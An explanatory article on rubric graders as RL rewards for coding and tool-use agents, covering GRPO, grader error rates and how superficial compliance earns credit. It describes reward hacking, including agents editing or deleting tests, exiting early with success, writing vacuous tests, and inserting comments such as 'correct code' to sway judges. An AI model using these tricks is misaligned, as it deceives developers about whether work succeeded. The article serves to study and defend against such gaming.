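# Rubric graders as rewards for code and tool use: how superficial compliance earns credit without correct results

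## Two ways to reward code: run it or have a model grade it

Large language models first learn to write software by predicting text, including a lot of code. Developers then train them further by reinforcement learning. The model being trained, called the policy, attempts a task, a verifier turns the attempt into a number called the reward, and an optimiser changes the model's parameters to make high-reward attempts more likely. For code, the verifier can run the work and check what happens, or it can be a second language model that grades the work against a rubric, which is a written list of criteria. Some developers now combine the two.

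The tasks range from writing a single function for a programming contest to fixing a bug in a repository (the full set of files in a software project). On repository tasks, the policy works as an agent that opens files, runs commands, calls tools and finally submits a patch (a set of edits to the code). The record of these steps is called a trajectory.

### How a score becomes a training signal

A common algorithm for this training is Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which DeepSeek-AI (2025), in *DeepSeek-R1*, used to train its reasoning models. For each task the policy produces a group of outputs; DeepSeek-AI sampled 16 per question. The verifier scores every one of them. GRPO then computes an advantage for each output:

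Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean of the group's rewards) / (standard deviation of the group's rewards)

Here rᵢ is the reward of output i. Training makes outputs with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely. Suppose a policy writes eight programs for one task, and three pass the tests (reward 1) while five fail (reward 0). The mean is 0.375 and the standard deviation about 0.48, so each passing program has an advantage of about +1.29 and each failing one about −0.77. The advantage compares an output only with others in its group, so a mediocre output becomes more likely if the rest of the group is worse.

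When all the rewards in a group are equal, the standard deviation is zero and the formula is undefined. Standard implementations then set every advantage to zero, as *SCOPE-RL* (2026) explains, so the task contributes nothing to that update. Bay and Yearick (2026), in *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number*, proved that for pass/fail rewards the update scales exactly with the standard deviation. With k correct outputs out of G, the standard deviation is √(k(G − k))/G, which peaks when half the group passes. From recorded solve rates on 215,608 mathematics problems, they calculated that 44% of groups of eight would be unanimous and so contribute nothing. Some variants of GRPO drop the division by the standard deviation but keep the comparison with the group mean.

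GRPO accepts any single number as a reward, not just 0 or 1, so a rubric score can replace a test result without any other change to the training loop.

### Rewards from running the work

Execution-based reward depends on what happens when the code or tool call runs. A similar method in mathematics is to compare the answer with a known one. Cheng, Hao and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Reinforcement Learning for LLM Reasoning from A Cross-Domain Perspective*, used both for a training set of 92,000 problems from six domains. For mathematics, a program extracted the final answer from a designated place in the output, normalised it and compared it with the reference. For code, the verifier ran the submission against a suite of tests and gave a reward of 1 only if every test passed. Science answers were more open-ended, so a small language model judged whether the response agreed with the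 reference.

Repository tasks rely on unit tests, short programs that call a piece of code and check the result. *The Verification Horizon* (Alibaba's Qwen Team, 2026) describes a pipeline that builds such tasks from GitHub pull requests, which are proposed changes to a project's code. The pipeline separates each change into the fix and its tests, and restores the repository to its state before the fix. The resulting verifier must fail on the buggy code and pass on the fixed code; if it doesn't, an agent repairs the verifier and tries again. Developers usually distinguish "fail-to-pass" tests, which expose the bug, from "pass-to-pass" tests, which confirm that the patch has broken nothing else.

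Tool-use tasks often have no test suite, but a program can check the state they leave behind. If the task was to move a booking to another day, the program can inspect the database afterwards to see whether the booking moved. One component of the reward described in *EnvFactory* (2026) compares the final database with the correct one. This comparison can't show whether a lookup was done correctly, because the database is the same whether the agent read the right record, the wrong one or none. *EnvFactory* therefore adds a second component, which matches the agent's sequence of tool calls against a reference sequence, and subtracts a penalty for excessive length.

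Some systems combine the two methods. In *Agent World Model* (2026), a malformed tool call ends the attempt at once with a reward of −1, and a language model assisted by code judges the outcome of attempts that finish normally.

### Rewards from a rubric

A rubric is a list of written criteria for one task, each with a weight. A rubric grader, itself a language model, decides which criteria an output meets, and a formula turns the verdicts into a reward. The current form of the method dates from July 2025, when Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Rubrics as Rewards*, set it out as

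r = (w₁c₁ + w₂c₂ + … + wₖcₖ) / (w₁ + w₂ + … + wₖ)

where wⱼ is the weight of criterion j, and cⱼ is 1 if the output meets it and 0 if not. The verdicts can also be graded, anywhere between 0 and 1. Division by the total weight puts every task on the same scale, whether its rubric has seven items or twenty.

Gunjal and colleagues had a language model write 7 to 20 rubric items for each prompt, guided by a reference answer, and label each item by importance. "Essential" items had a weight of 1.0, "Important" ones 0.7 and "Optional" ones 0.3, while "Pitfall" items, which check whether the response avoids a likely error, had 0.9. The policy produced 16 responses per prompt, a small grading model scored them, and GRPO used the scores to update the policy. In a second variant, the grader received the whole rubric and returned one overall score from 1 to 10, which avoids hand-set weights. *A Survey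 on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* (2026) notes that separate verdicts require many calls to the grader, while a single overall score is harder to trace back to individual criteria.

The evidence in *Rubrics as Rewards* comes from medicine and science, not from code. The best variant, which used a single overall mark, beat training with a plain 1-to-10 rating by up to 31% in relative terms on HealthBench, a test built from clinical conversations, and by 7% on a set of hard multiple-choice science questions. A fixed list of generic criteria did worse than rubrics written for each prompt, which is one reason later systems generate a rubric for each task.

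Gunjal and colleagues also point out that a test suite is a special case of their formula, a rubric with a single criterion that a program checks. When there is more than one criterion, the sum lets success on one item make up for failure on another. *Agentic Rubrics as Contextual Verifiers for SWE Agents* (Raghavendra, Gunjal and colleagues, 2026) uses the same weighted average for code, with each item weighted 3 (must-have), 2 (important) or 1 (nice-to-have). Suppose a rubric has one must-have item, two important ones and one nice-to-have, for a total weight of 8. A patch that misses only the nice-to-have item scores 7/8, or 0.875. A patch that misses only the must-have item scores 5/8, or 0.625. If the must-have item requires the correct result, the second patch does not work but still gets most of the reward. An all-or-nothing test of that result would have given it zero.

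In Raghavendra and colleagues' system, an agent explores the repository to write the rubric, but the model that grades the patches does not run any code. This makes it a static grader rather than an agentic one, which can open files or run the code before judging.

### Why developers want rubrics for code

One reason to have a model grade code by reading it, even though code can be run, is that running tests takes a lot of setup. A test-based reward requires a working copy of the project with all its dependencies, on which the tests run reliably, and most repositories do not come with one. Han, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *SWE-TRACE*, started with more than 1,000 GitHub repositories and found 77 that would build in a container and had runnable tests. The KwaiKAT Team (2026), in the *KAT-Coder-V2.5 Technical Report*, raised its success rate at building environments automatically from 16.5%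 to 57.2% with a dedicated system of agents, templates and stored recipes.

A finished environment can also give wrong results. In the same team's early training runs, roughly 16% of sampled trajectories contained at least one failure caused by the sandbox rather than the policy, and one class of bugs corrupted the verifier's output on 6% to 7% of samples. A static grader needs no sandbox at grading time, but it also makes errors.

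The second reason to use a rubric is that test rewards are sparse. A repository task can take hundreds of steps, and a test suite returns one bit at the end. If every attempt in a group fails, GRPO has no reward differences to learn from, even when one attempt found the faulty function and another never opened the right file. If every attempt passes, a clean ten-line fix earns the same reward as a sprawling one that took five times as long. Rubric scores usually differ within such groups, so the policy can keep learning. But when every attempt fails, the rubric alone determines which failures are reinforced.

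Tests also leave out much of what users want. The Qwen Team writes that unit tests cover "only a thin layer of intent", and it uses rubric graders for web pages, where layout, visual quality and ease of use matter and a pass/fail test can check little. Test suites also have faults in what they do cover, such as checks that reject a correct solution, which weakens the case for using tests as the standard for judging rubrics.

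### Two rubrics in current use

KAT-Coder-V2.5 is a coding model that the Chinese video company Kuaishou released in July 2026. Its developers train it with Proximal Policy Optimization, which is older than GRPO and estimates advantages with a second network instead of a group average. The largest part of the reward comes from running tests, and the model gets full marks for that part only if every fail-to-pass and pass-to-pass test succeeds. Smaller terms penalise faulty tool calls and garbled text, and give failed attempts some credit for finding the right files or passing some of the tests.

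On top of this sits a rubric that covers the whole trajectory. The KwaiKAT Team derived it by hand from recurring failures in real trajectories, and most of its published criteria describe bad habits:

- The agent edits the code without first reproducing the bug or running any test.
- After the fix, it writes no script to check the failure that the task described, or skips existing tests that cover it.
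- It checks only the reported failure and runs no broader tests for side effects.
- It packs long programs into a single command line, or calls the tests repeatedly from the wrong place.

These criteria concern conduct, so an agent can satisfy all of them and still submit a patch that does not work. The test result therefore has to count most. An off-the-shelf model did not apply the rubric strictly enough, so the team trained a grader on human-annotated trajectories. Its reward was the share of genuine violations it found, minus a penalty for each false alarm. According to the team, this training reduced errors from "superficial keyword matching" when the grader judged what agents did after a fix. The untrained grader had sometimes reacted to what only looked like a check. The report includes no training run without the rubric, so the rubric's own contribution is unknown.

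SWE-TRACE, from researchers at the phone maker vivo, writes a new rubric for every issue. A model uses the bug report, the repository and the available task data to list which files and functions a good solution should touch and what kind of edit it should make. Other criteria cover discipline (the agent should locate, edit and verify, without repeating useless checks) and a reasonable number of steps. A trained scoring model rates how well the finished trajectory meets each criterion, from 0 to 1, and the weighted sum of these ratings is the rubric score. Han and colleagues add this score to the test result so that every passing trajectory outranks every failing one, and they train with GRPO.

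They also ran the comparison that the KAT-Coder report lacks. From the same starting checkpoint, they trained one model on test results alone and another on tests plus rubric, then measured both on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real GitHub issues. The rubric raised the share of resolved issues from 36.2% to 38.9% for a model with 4 billion parameters, and from 61.1% to 63.5% for one with 30 billion. It also reduced the tokens used per issue by about 10% at both sizes. The gains are modest, and because this rubric can only rank attempts with the same test outcome, they provide little evidence about how well a rubric would work without tests.

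*Beyond Verifiable Rewards* (2026) similarly grades conduct, scoring software agents on how closely they follow a prescribed workflow, how much information each action reveals, how sound their strategy is and how many avoidable errors they make.

### Reward hacking

Reward hacking means raising the measured reward without completing the intended task. It is possible because every verifier measures a proxy for what the developer wants, and training reinforces whatever raises that proxy, whether or not the policy intends to cheat.

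Agents can hack execution-based rewards too. The Qwen Team describes agents that fetched the original fix from the internet or altered the tests. But developers have worried more about learned graders. DeepSeek-AI kept neural reward models out of its training on mathematics, code and logic because it had found them susceptible to reward hacking at large scale. A rubric grader is also a neural network, and although written criteria narrow what it has to decide, they can also be gamed. According to *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models*, models learn to satisfy criteria for completeness in written answers with filler.

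## What superficial compliance is: naming a tool, using it and getting the right result

Superficial compliance means showing the features that a criterion requires without achieving the result they stand for. In code, the counterpart of filler is naming or calling a tool without getting the right result from it. For example, a developer who writes the criterion "uses the customer search tool" wants the program to find the right customer, but a program that searches for the wrong name also meets the criterion.

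Simple programs that check answers have the same weakness as language-model graders. *Breaking the Exploration Bottleneck* (2025) describes "shallow compliance" with a request for a one-sentence restaurant review that contains the word "delicious" at least five times. An answer that only repeats the word passes a program that counts occurrences. A rubric grader should reject that answer because it is plainly not a review. Wrong code is harder to spot, since a program with one mistaken line can look correct.

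### Five steps from the name to the result

Getting a result from a tool takes five steps:

1. The code names the tool, for instance in an import line.
2. The code calls the tool.
3. The call succeeds, which means that it runs without error and returns the right output for the arguments it received.
4. The rest of the program, or the agent, uses that output.
5. The final result is correct.

Each step can fail even when the earlier ones succeed. A program may import a library and never call it, or call it and then print a number that came from somewhere else. A program can also reach a correct result with a different tool, or with none. A criterion about an early step can therefore give credit for a wrong result or deny it for a correct one.

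Unused output is common in ordinary agent work. *System Optimizations for Cost-Efficient Agent Harnesses* (2026) counted output as used if the agent later referred to a value in it, and found that agents never used 36% of their tool outputs. Much of this is harmless, since an agent often has to open a file to learn that it is irrelevant. But a criterion that gives credit for calling a tool also gives credit for calls whose output is never used.

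Even when an agent uses a tool's output, the tool may not be why its answer is correct. *With Tools or Because of Tools?* (2026) studied this in multimodal agents, which work with images as well as text, rather than in coding agents. Most of their tool calls were on questions that a reference run without tools already answered correctly, and many calls failed to turn a wrong answer into a right one.

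### What a grader can observe

How many of the five steps a grader can check depends on the evidence it receives.

| Step | Code alone | Log of an earlier run | Final files | Live run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Names the tool | Yes | Usually | Rarely | Yes |
| Calls it | Shows the call, but not whether the program reaches it | Yes, if the log records calls | Rarely | Yes |
| Call succeeds | No, apart from some visible errors | Yes, if the log records errors and return values | Indirectly | Yes |
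| Output is used | Often, by following the variable | Partly, if later steps repeat its values | Indirectly | Yes, by changing the output and watching the result |
| Result is correct | Only by inference | If the log shows the result and the grader knows the right one | If the grader knows the right one | For the inputs tried, if the grader knows the right results |

How much a log or file proves depends on where it came from. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* points out that an agent's closing message saying it has booked a flight does not show that the reservation exists. A results file is no better as evidence if the agent typed the numbers into it by hand.

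*PaperBench* (Starace, Jaffe and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark OpenAI built in April 2025, grades code, execution and results separately. Agents try to replicate 20 machine-learning papers, and the rubrics contain 8,316 pass/fail criteria. Before grading, the benchmark reruns each submission on a fresh machine to separate real outputs from numbers the agent wrote in earlier. The grading model then gets different files for each type of criterion. For code, it gets the source files, the documentation and the script that starts the run. For execution, it also gets the log. For results, it gets the log and the output files but not the source code.

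Starace and colleagues point out that criteria about code would be enough in principle, because fully correct code produces the right results, but that in practice nobody can fully determine whether code is correct without running it. They also offer a version that grades only the code, which cuts the cost of grading by about 85%. Its scores correlated only weakly with those of the full benchmark (r = 0.48 for OpenAI's o1).

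A static grader can catch some failures that would appear at run time. The judge in *Repository-Grounded Rubrics for Execution-Free Evaluation of Coding Agents* (Gerek, Zahorulko and colleagues, 2026) receives only the task description and the patch. If a patch changes a function's parameters but leaves calls in the old form, the fault is in the text, and a judge that misses it has made an error. Other failures depend on information that exists only when the code runs, and a high score gives no assurance against those. The paper defines a score of 0.8 as an estimate that the patch meets 80% of the rubric's weighted requirements, not as the probability that it passes the tests or the share of the task that is complete. In training, GRPO receives only the number, without these qualifications.

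### Partial progress, tampering and messages to the grader

Partial credit often rewards real work, such as finding a bug, even when the agent never finishes the task. Anthropic recommends it in evaluations because a support agent that identifies the problem and verifies the customer, but fails to issue the refund, has done better than one that fails immediately.

Partial progress, such as locating a bug, would help someone finish the task, while superficial compliance, such as searching for the wrong customer, would not. A list of tool calls may show the two in the same way. Telling them apart is hard even with rubrics that a strong model builds from past successes and failures. In *Before the Rollout Ends*, Yao, Zeng and colleagues (2026) used such rubrics to score unfinished attempts. The ranking agreed with the eventual test results in 60.9% of 21,938 pairs, where guessing would give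 about 50%. Some disagreements may come from progress that the tests ignore or from what the agent did after the cut-off, so the figure does not give the grader's error rate.

Superficial compliance satisfies a check as written, so it differs from tampering, which changes the check itself. *Coding or Cheating?* (2026) lists the known ways to hack a test-based reward, including editing or deleting tests and exiting early with a success status. It also lists special-casing the test inputs, which is the closest thing to superficial compliance when the grader runs the code, because the code passes the check without solving the problem.

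*FrogNano* (2026), which trains a small coding agent, sorts suspicious attempts into categories. It counts a patch as reward hacking if it weakens certain existing tests or changes how the test runner selects or evaluates tests. It does not count timeouts or inability. It also does not count a "vacuous" test on its own, meaning one the agent writes and presents as proof although it can't fail or has no connection to the code. Excluding vacuous tests is reasonable where hidden tests decide the reward, because a vacuous test then earns nothing. Under a rubric like KAT-Coder's, which penalises agents that write no check after a fix, such a test could spare the agent a penalty unless the grader examines it.

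An output can also contain text addressed to the grader, such as a code comment saying that the solution meets every criterion and deserves full marks. Such text is meant to influence the grader directly, and a developer can remove comments before grading. Removing them does not prevent superficial compliance, which consists of ordinary code.

As with reward hacking in general, intent makes no difference, so an honest mistake like the one in the example below counts too.

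### A worked example

Suppose a task asks only for the slope of a straight line fitted to sensor data. The data file has a status column in which 0 means a good reading and 1 means a faulty one. A developer wrote the rubric from a reference solution that loads the file with pandas, a Python library for tables, and fits the line with linregress, a function from the SciPy library.

The policy writes four programs. Program A follows the reference solution closely but reads the status column the wrong way round, so it throws away the good rows and fits a line to the faulty ones. Program B reads the file with Python's built-in csv module, removes the faulty rows, fits the line with a different function and gets the correct slope. The other two programs, both labelled D, load the data with pandas and stop.

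| Criterion | Weight | A | B | Each D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loads the data with pandas | 2 | Met | Not met | Met |
| Removes the faulty rows | 2 | Looks met | Met | Not met |
| Calls linregress | 2 | Met | Not met | Not met |
| Prints three decimals | 1 | Met | Met | Not met |
| Gets the correct slope | 3 | Not met | Met | Not met |

A lenient grader compares the printed slope with the right one and rejects A on the last criterion, but it accepts the filter because the code removes some rows by status. A then scores 7 out of 10, B scores 6 and each D scores 2. The mean reward is 0.425 and the standard deviation is about 0.228, so A's advantage is (0.7 − 0.425)/0.228, or +1.21. The table lists the rewards under four verifiers, with the advantages in brackets.

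| Verifier | A | B | Each D |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lenient grader | 0.7 (+1.21) | 0.6 (+0.77) | 0.2 (−0.99) |
| Strict grader that rejects A's filter | 0.5 (+0.70) | 0.6 (+1.26) | 0.2 (−0.98) |
| Static grader that assumes A's slope is right | 1.0 (+1.51) | 0.6 (+0.30) | 0.2 (−0.90) |
| Execution, checking only the slope | 0 (−0.58) | 1 (+1.73) | 0 (−0.58) |

Under the lenient grader, training reinforces the wrong program, A, more strongly than the correct one, B. The strict grader makes no mistakes and ranks B highest, but A still has a positive advantage because its score is above the group average of 0.375. The static grader is given only the code, and A's code looks sound, so A gets full marks and training barely reinforces B. Training makes A less likely only when the grade comes from running the code.

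A's advantage also depends on the rest of the group. If the strict grader scored A alongside three copies of B, A would score lowest of the four and get an advantage of −1.73. Alongside three copies of D, it would get +1.73, the same advantage that execution gives the only correct program in a group. Wrong programs like A are therefore rewarded most on tasks that the policy can't yet solve.

### Grader error, partial credit and criteria tied to one route

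Program A profits from three separate faults, and mending one leaves the others in place.

A grader error is a wrong verdict on a criterion. Accepting A's filter or assuming that its slope is right would be a false positive. *Can LLM-as-a-Judge Reliably Verify Rubrics in Agentic Scenarios?* (2026) reports a real case from coding, where a criterion required the agent to merge similar tests into parameterised ones. The grader, GPT-5.4, found some parameterised tests, missed the repetitive ones that remained and marked the criterion as met. Researchers have measured how often graders make such errors, but A gains even with the strict grader in the example, which makes none.

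A earns half the marks there through partial credit for three true statements about the program. *The Hitchhikers Guide to Rubric Quality Understanding and Enrichment* (Aich, Qi and colleagues, 2026) calls excessive partial credit "miscalibrated weighting" and measures it as the largest share of the score that a response can keep after failing one essential criterion and meeting all the others. If the slope is the only essential criterion in the example, that share is 0.7.

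Across 60 rubrics that human experts wrote for professional and command-line tasks, the worst case averaged 0.95. This figure rises with the length of a rubric because each item in a long list carries little weight. A language model playing five personas, rather than human experts, decided which criteria were essential. Using the same panel, Aich and colleagues found that 10 of the 48 rubrics they could rank tended to give more weight to the less essential criteria.

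Giving the result more weight helps only if the weight is very large. With the strict grader, the weight on the slope would have to rise from 3 to more than 8 before A's advantage turned negative, and the other four criteria together weigh only 7. With the lenient grader, it would have to exceed 14.

Correct programs can lose points when a criterion requires a particular method. B loses 4 of its 10 points because it doesn't use pandas or linregress, which the task never mentioned. Aich and colleagues call such a criterion "rigid". One of their examples of a sound rubric, for almost the same task, awards points for parsing a CSV file correctly without prescribing pandas or the csv module. Anthropic likewise found it too rigid to check for a fixed sequence of tool calls, because agents regularly find valid approaches that the designers didn't expect. Requiring a particular tool is legitimate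 if the user asks for it.

Writing criteria that every correct solution can meet is difficult, even for developers who try. Gerek and colleagues told their rubric-writing agent to avoid implementation choices that the task doesn't require, but among patches that passed the tests, those that resembled the reference solution still scored higher. The difference was largest on criteria about which files to change. They distinguish this fault from wrong verdicts by the judge, since a better judge would still apply a badly chosen criterion.

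Removing the pandas and linregress criteria leaves a total weight of 6. The lenient grader would then give A 0.5 and B 1.0, with advantages of +0.30 and +1.51. B now scores higher, but A's advantage is still positive. If the grader also rejects the filter, A's score falls to 0.17 and its advantage to −0.30. In this group, A's advantage becomes negative only after the developer corrects both the criteria and the grader, though A still earns some partial credit.

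Developers can also check a rubric for weak criteria before using it. In *Rubricon*, Tkachenko, Goh and colleagues (2026) use a language model to flag criteria that an evasive or weak answer could satisfy, then delete them. They also delete any criterion that a weaker model's answers meet clearly more often than a stronger model's. They tested the method on professional, consumer, clinical and general questions, not on code. In the example, such a check might well remove the pandas criterion, which both D programs meet without doing anything else.

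### A judge that scores visible structure

Some developers deliberately ask a grader to judge how code is built instead of what it returns. *Joint Optimization of Tool Creation and Use for Large Language Model Agents* (Tam, Lin and colleagues, 2026) trains a small model to write its own tools. The model receives four questions with their answers and writes a Python function that should solve all questions of that kind, along with a schema, a structured description of the function's name and parameters. A language model grader then scores the tool from 0 to 5 on each of code correctness, clarity, schema quality, agreement between schema and code, and overall quality.

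Tam and colleagues tell this judge not to execute the code mentally or check its numerical output, because doing so is "unreliable". They tell it to look instead for problems visible in the text, such as unfinished branches, fragile parsing, silently ignored errors and limits that fit only some inputs. The judge must also compare the code with the sample questions and decide whether the method suits the task.

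The prompt includes a warning against rewarding polish. In one of its scored examples, the task is to solve a fifth-degree equation, and the tool is a tidy, well-documented function that handles only quadratic equations. The tool gets 4 for clarity but 1 for correctness and 1 overall. An ugly tool with a workable method gets 3 for correctness. The overall mark cannot exceed the correctness mark by more than one point.

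These rules catch a method that can't work, but not a wrong detail inside a suitable method. If Program A were a tool, a judge following them would find complete code and an appropriate library, and would have little reason to give it a low mark. *RubricRefine* (2026) also uses a judge that grades code before anyone runs it, but this judge has to decide whether the code would work, looking for missing calls, wrong order and wrong arguments. This stricter check may catch more faults, but the judge still has no output to examine.

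Tam and colleagues check correctness without relying on the judge. They give another model only the schema and have it use the tool on 16 new, harder questions. The policy earns the fraction that this model answers correctly, counting only answers that came through a successful tool call. A further 0.5 depends on whether the function and the schema match in name and parameters. The judge's score is a separate training reward. In a second type of task, the policy earns credit for using a tool to reach the right answer.

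The structural judge was useful when combined with execution. On types of problem absent from training, the full system reached 78.3% accuracy, compared with 67.8% without the judge. On questions about large tables, accuracy was 40.4% with the judge and 18.3% without it, but on questions about images there was no difference. Tam and colleagues did not train with the judge alone, so the comparison does not show what a model would learn from the judge's scores without execution.

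An earlier version of the system failed where the judge was more lenient than the other checks. If the schema named a function missing from the code, a format-checking program gave the tool zero, but the judge's scoring rule only halved its mark. The judge's prompt also favored code split into several well-named functions. After the fifth training step, the share of tools that failed the format check rose from 2.6% to 23.9%, and then to 28.6%. Over the same two steps, the average share of questions answered correctly fell from 66% to 33%.

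Tam and colleagues say the judge reinforced a style that led the policy to stop using the required function name. This explanation is plausible but not fully tested. The system stopped the broken attempts before the judge scored them, so the judge could have encouraged the fault only indirectly. They changed the mark for a missing function to zero and added the requirement to the judge's prompt. They also advise developers to consider a gate that withholds the judge's reward whenever the format check fails.

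## How often graders credit criteria that code does not meet

A grader can produce false positives before any training takes place. Researchers measure how often this happens by comparing its verdicts with human labels or test results. In the reported results, graders accept between almost none and half of incorrect programs, depending on the grader, the evidence it is given and the kind of mistake in the code.

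### Verdicts on long agent trajectories

*Can LLM-as-a-Judge Reliably Verify Rubrics in Agentic Scenarios?* introduced the RuVerBench benchmark in June 2026, which provides the measurement closest to rubric grading. Its coding part contains 843 criteria, each paired with the trajectory of an agent working in a software repository. The trajectories average 49,400 tokens, and some run to 180 turns. A static grader reads the whole trajectory, including tool calls and their outputs, and decides whether the agent met one criterion.

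Two groups of people independently labelled every criterion, and the researchers settled disagreements by rechecking the evidence. They had already dropped about 6% of the candidate criteria as ambiguous or impossible to check, so the graders' criteria were clearer than those in many real rubrics.

The agents met 698 of the criteria and missed 145. A grader that approved everything would therefore be right 83% of the time. To prevent this, RuVerBench uses balanced accuracy:

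balanced accuracy = ½ × (share of met criteria marked as met + share of unmet criteria marked as unmet)

A grader that approves everything scores 50 out of 100 on this measure, the same as random guessing. The benchmark calculates this score separately for four categories (the requested task, planning, tool use, and system or project rules) and averages the results. The table gives the overall and tool-use scores for six of the 18 models tested.

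| Grader | Overall | Tool use |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 89.4 | 89.7 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 86.5 | 90.3 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 85.0 | 81.8 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 83.0 | 72.1 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 77.1 | 73.6 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 72.3 | 59.2 |

GPT-5.4 came first overall, close to the human reference of 90.5, which is the average of the two labelling groups' scores (94.8 and 86.2). This average slightly overstates human performance, because wherever the two groups agreed, their answer counted as correct.

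Human labels on such long records can also be wrong. *AgentLens* (2026), another evaluation of coding agents, describes grading trajectories by hand as exhausting and error-prone. In its informal trials, a language model agreed with the annotators at least as often as they agreed with each other.

On tool use, the category closest to superficial compliance, scores ranged from 90.3 down to 59.2, which is not far above what guessing would score. This category has only about 92 criteria. If agents failed to meet the usual 17% of them, about 16 were unmet, and one wrong verdict on an unmet criterion would move the score by roughly three points. The difference between Gemini and GPT-5.4 is therefore too small to be meaningful, although the 31-point gap between the highest and lowest scores is large enough.

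Tool-use criteria are hard to grade because the evidence is scattered. A grader may have to inspect every call in the trajectory, compare its arguments with the tool's specification and check what the tool returned. *SWE-MISBEHAVIOR* (2026) found a similar pattern when it compared three language-model judges with human labels on 200 coding-agent runs. The judges agreed well with people on whether an agent had read a file or damaged its environment, but less well on whether it had followed its instructions, which requires combining actions from the whole log.

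### Accepting part of a requirement and inventing another

RuVerBench's review of wrong verdicts by leading models found two main kinds of error. The first is treating a partly met criterion as fully met. In one case, adapted from a real trajectory, a hidden instruction told the agent to keep secret keys private and not to mention the rule itself. The agent refused to reveal a key but mentioned the rule in its refusal. The criterion required the agent not to disclose its instructions, and the grader marked it as met because the agent had protected the key.

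In the second kind of error, the grader adds requirements that the criterion does not contain, such as particular wording or an explanation nobody asked for. This usually produces false negatives, but a grader can also replace the stated requirement with its own and give credit for meeting it. One criterion in the benchmark required all visible output to be in Chinese, but DeepSeek V4 Pro passed an agent that answered in English, on the grounds that the user had written in English.

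On coding tasks, GPT-5.4 tended to be too strict and often treated optional steps as required, while Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.7 more often overlooked missing steps. The three models' sets of errors overlapped by only 20.6% on average, so two graders with similar scores can reward different behavior.

### Strict prompts, batches and repeated votes

The researchers tested three of the simple adjustments developers can make to a grader, using six models and a fixed fifth of RuVerBench, or about 170 coding criteria. The sample is small, so only the larger differences deserve much weight.

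A strict prompt told the grader to mark a criterion as met only if the agent had satisfied it explicitly and completely. With this prompt, balanced accuracy rose by 11.8 points for Qwen3.5-27B and 8.5 for GPT-OSS-120B, two of the weaker graders. It fell by 9.2 points for Kimi K2.6, the strongest of the six, and by 4.6 for GLM-5.1. The prompt presumably helps lenient graders but makes graders that are already strict reject good work.

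Grading several criteria in one call saves money because the grader reads the long trajectory only once, but it reduced accuracy. With two criteria per call, the loss ranged from 1.9 points for Seed 2.0 Pro to 20 for Kimi K2.6. With four or five, every model lost accuracy, and GLM-5.1 fell by 35 points at five. On research reports, which are not code tasks and are about a seventh as long, the changes were mostly small. A model that grades a ten-item rubric in one call may therefore be less accurate than when it grades one criterion at a time.

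The third method is to ask the same grader several times and take the majority verdict. Most of the benefit came from the first three to five votes, and the largest gain on coding criteria was 4.5 points. Voting helps only when the grader is usually right. If it gives the correct verdict with probability p, and the calls are independent, the probability that a majority of k votes (k odd) is correct is

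P = Σ C(k, j) pʲ (1 − p)ᵏ⁻ʲ, summed over j from (k + 1)/2 to k

where C(k, j) is the number of ways to choose j votes out of k. With p = 0.8, five votes raise the chance of a correct verdict from 80% to 94%. With p = 0.3, they lower it from 30% to 16%.

Across nine runs, GPT-OSS-120B was usually right on 80.2% of the coding criteria and usually wrong on the other 19.8%. On the second group, the share of correct verdicts fell from 10.5% with one vote to 4.4% with five and zero with nine. The zero follows from the group's definition, since a criterion misjudged in most of nine runs must also fail a nine-vote majority. Still, on about a fifth of the criteria, more votes from this model would only reinforce the error. Its overall score was 3.6 points lower with nine votes than with one.

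### Comments and names that change the verdict

Some errors come from features of the code that don't affect what it does. In *Don't Judge Code by Its Cover*, Moon, Hwang and colleagues (2025) collected programs submitted to a beginners' programming contest. For each of five languages, they took 200 problems, with one correct and one wrong solution to each, and removed all comments. They then changed the programs in six ways that didn't affect their behavior, such as adding a comment or renaming variables, and asked language models whether the code was correct.

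The table converts the reported accuracy figures for Python into the share of programs each judge accepted. All the judges are models from 2025 or earlier and are well behind current ones.

| Judge | Wrong programs, unchanged | Wrong, with the comment "correct code" | Wrong, with random variable names | Correct programs, unchanged | Correct, with a misleading comment |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 36.9% | 49.0% | 44.6% | 84.7% | 60.5% |
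| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 36.5% | 48.2% | 48.2% | 79.7% | 68.8% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 19.3% | 34.7% | 31.0% | 64.2% | 48.7% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 16.5% | 41.9% | 18.1% | 49.0% | 24.5% |

A two-word comment claiming that the code was correct made every judge accept more wrong programs, and Llama accepted them more than twice as often. Comments that misdescribed the task made judges reject correct programs. Judges usually accepted fewer programs when a comment suggested that a beginner had written the code, but a comment suggesting an expert had written it made little difference.

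Removing comments would not remove random names or unused functions. Adding a single unused function had no consistent effect, but when Moon and colleagues added eight to each program, Gemini's acceptance of wrong Python programs rose from 36.5% to 53.4%. Telling Gemini to write test cases before giving its verdict reduced the effect of the "correct code" comment on wrong programs from 11.7 points to 6.7, but Gemini then accepted only 63.8% of the unmodified correct programs.

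Newer work still finds the problem, though its results are less uniform. The closest replication is *CodeJudgeBench* (2026), which tested 26 judges, including models that reason at length before answering. All were sensitive to variable names, misleading comments and the order of the answers.

Zhao, Esmaeili and Fard (2026), in *Bias in the Loop*, used pairs of answers from the same benchmark, keeping the code the same and changing only a note about each answer in the judge's prompt. On code repair, a small model, Qwen3-4B, chose the correct answer 74% of the time when it came first. Describing that answer as a refined revision raised the figure to 84%. When the wrong answer came first, describing it the same way lowered accuracy from 80% to 68%. Some notes had the opposite of the intended effect. A note praising the correct answer for its rich formatting and trivia lowered a GPT judge's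 accuracy on test generation from 77% to 63%.

*The effort halo*, a blog post from the software vendor Faros AI, reports that its judges were more resistant to manipulation. They consistently favored certain coding styles, but extra comments, persuasive language, logging and error handling did not raise scores and sometimes lowered them. The crudest tricks, such as a comment that declares the code correct, may well no longer work on current graders. A stable preference for one style is still a problem in training, because the policy can learn that style.

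### Why judges misread code in both directions

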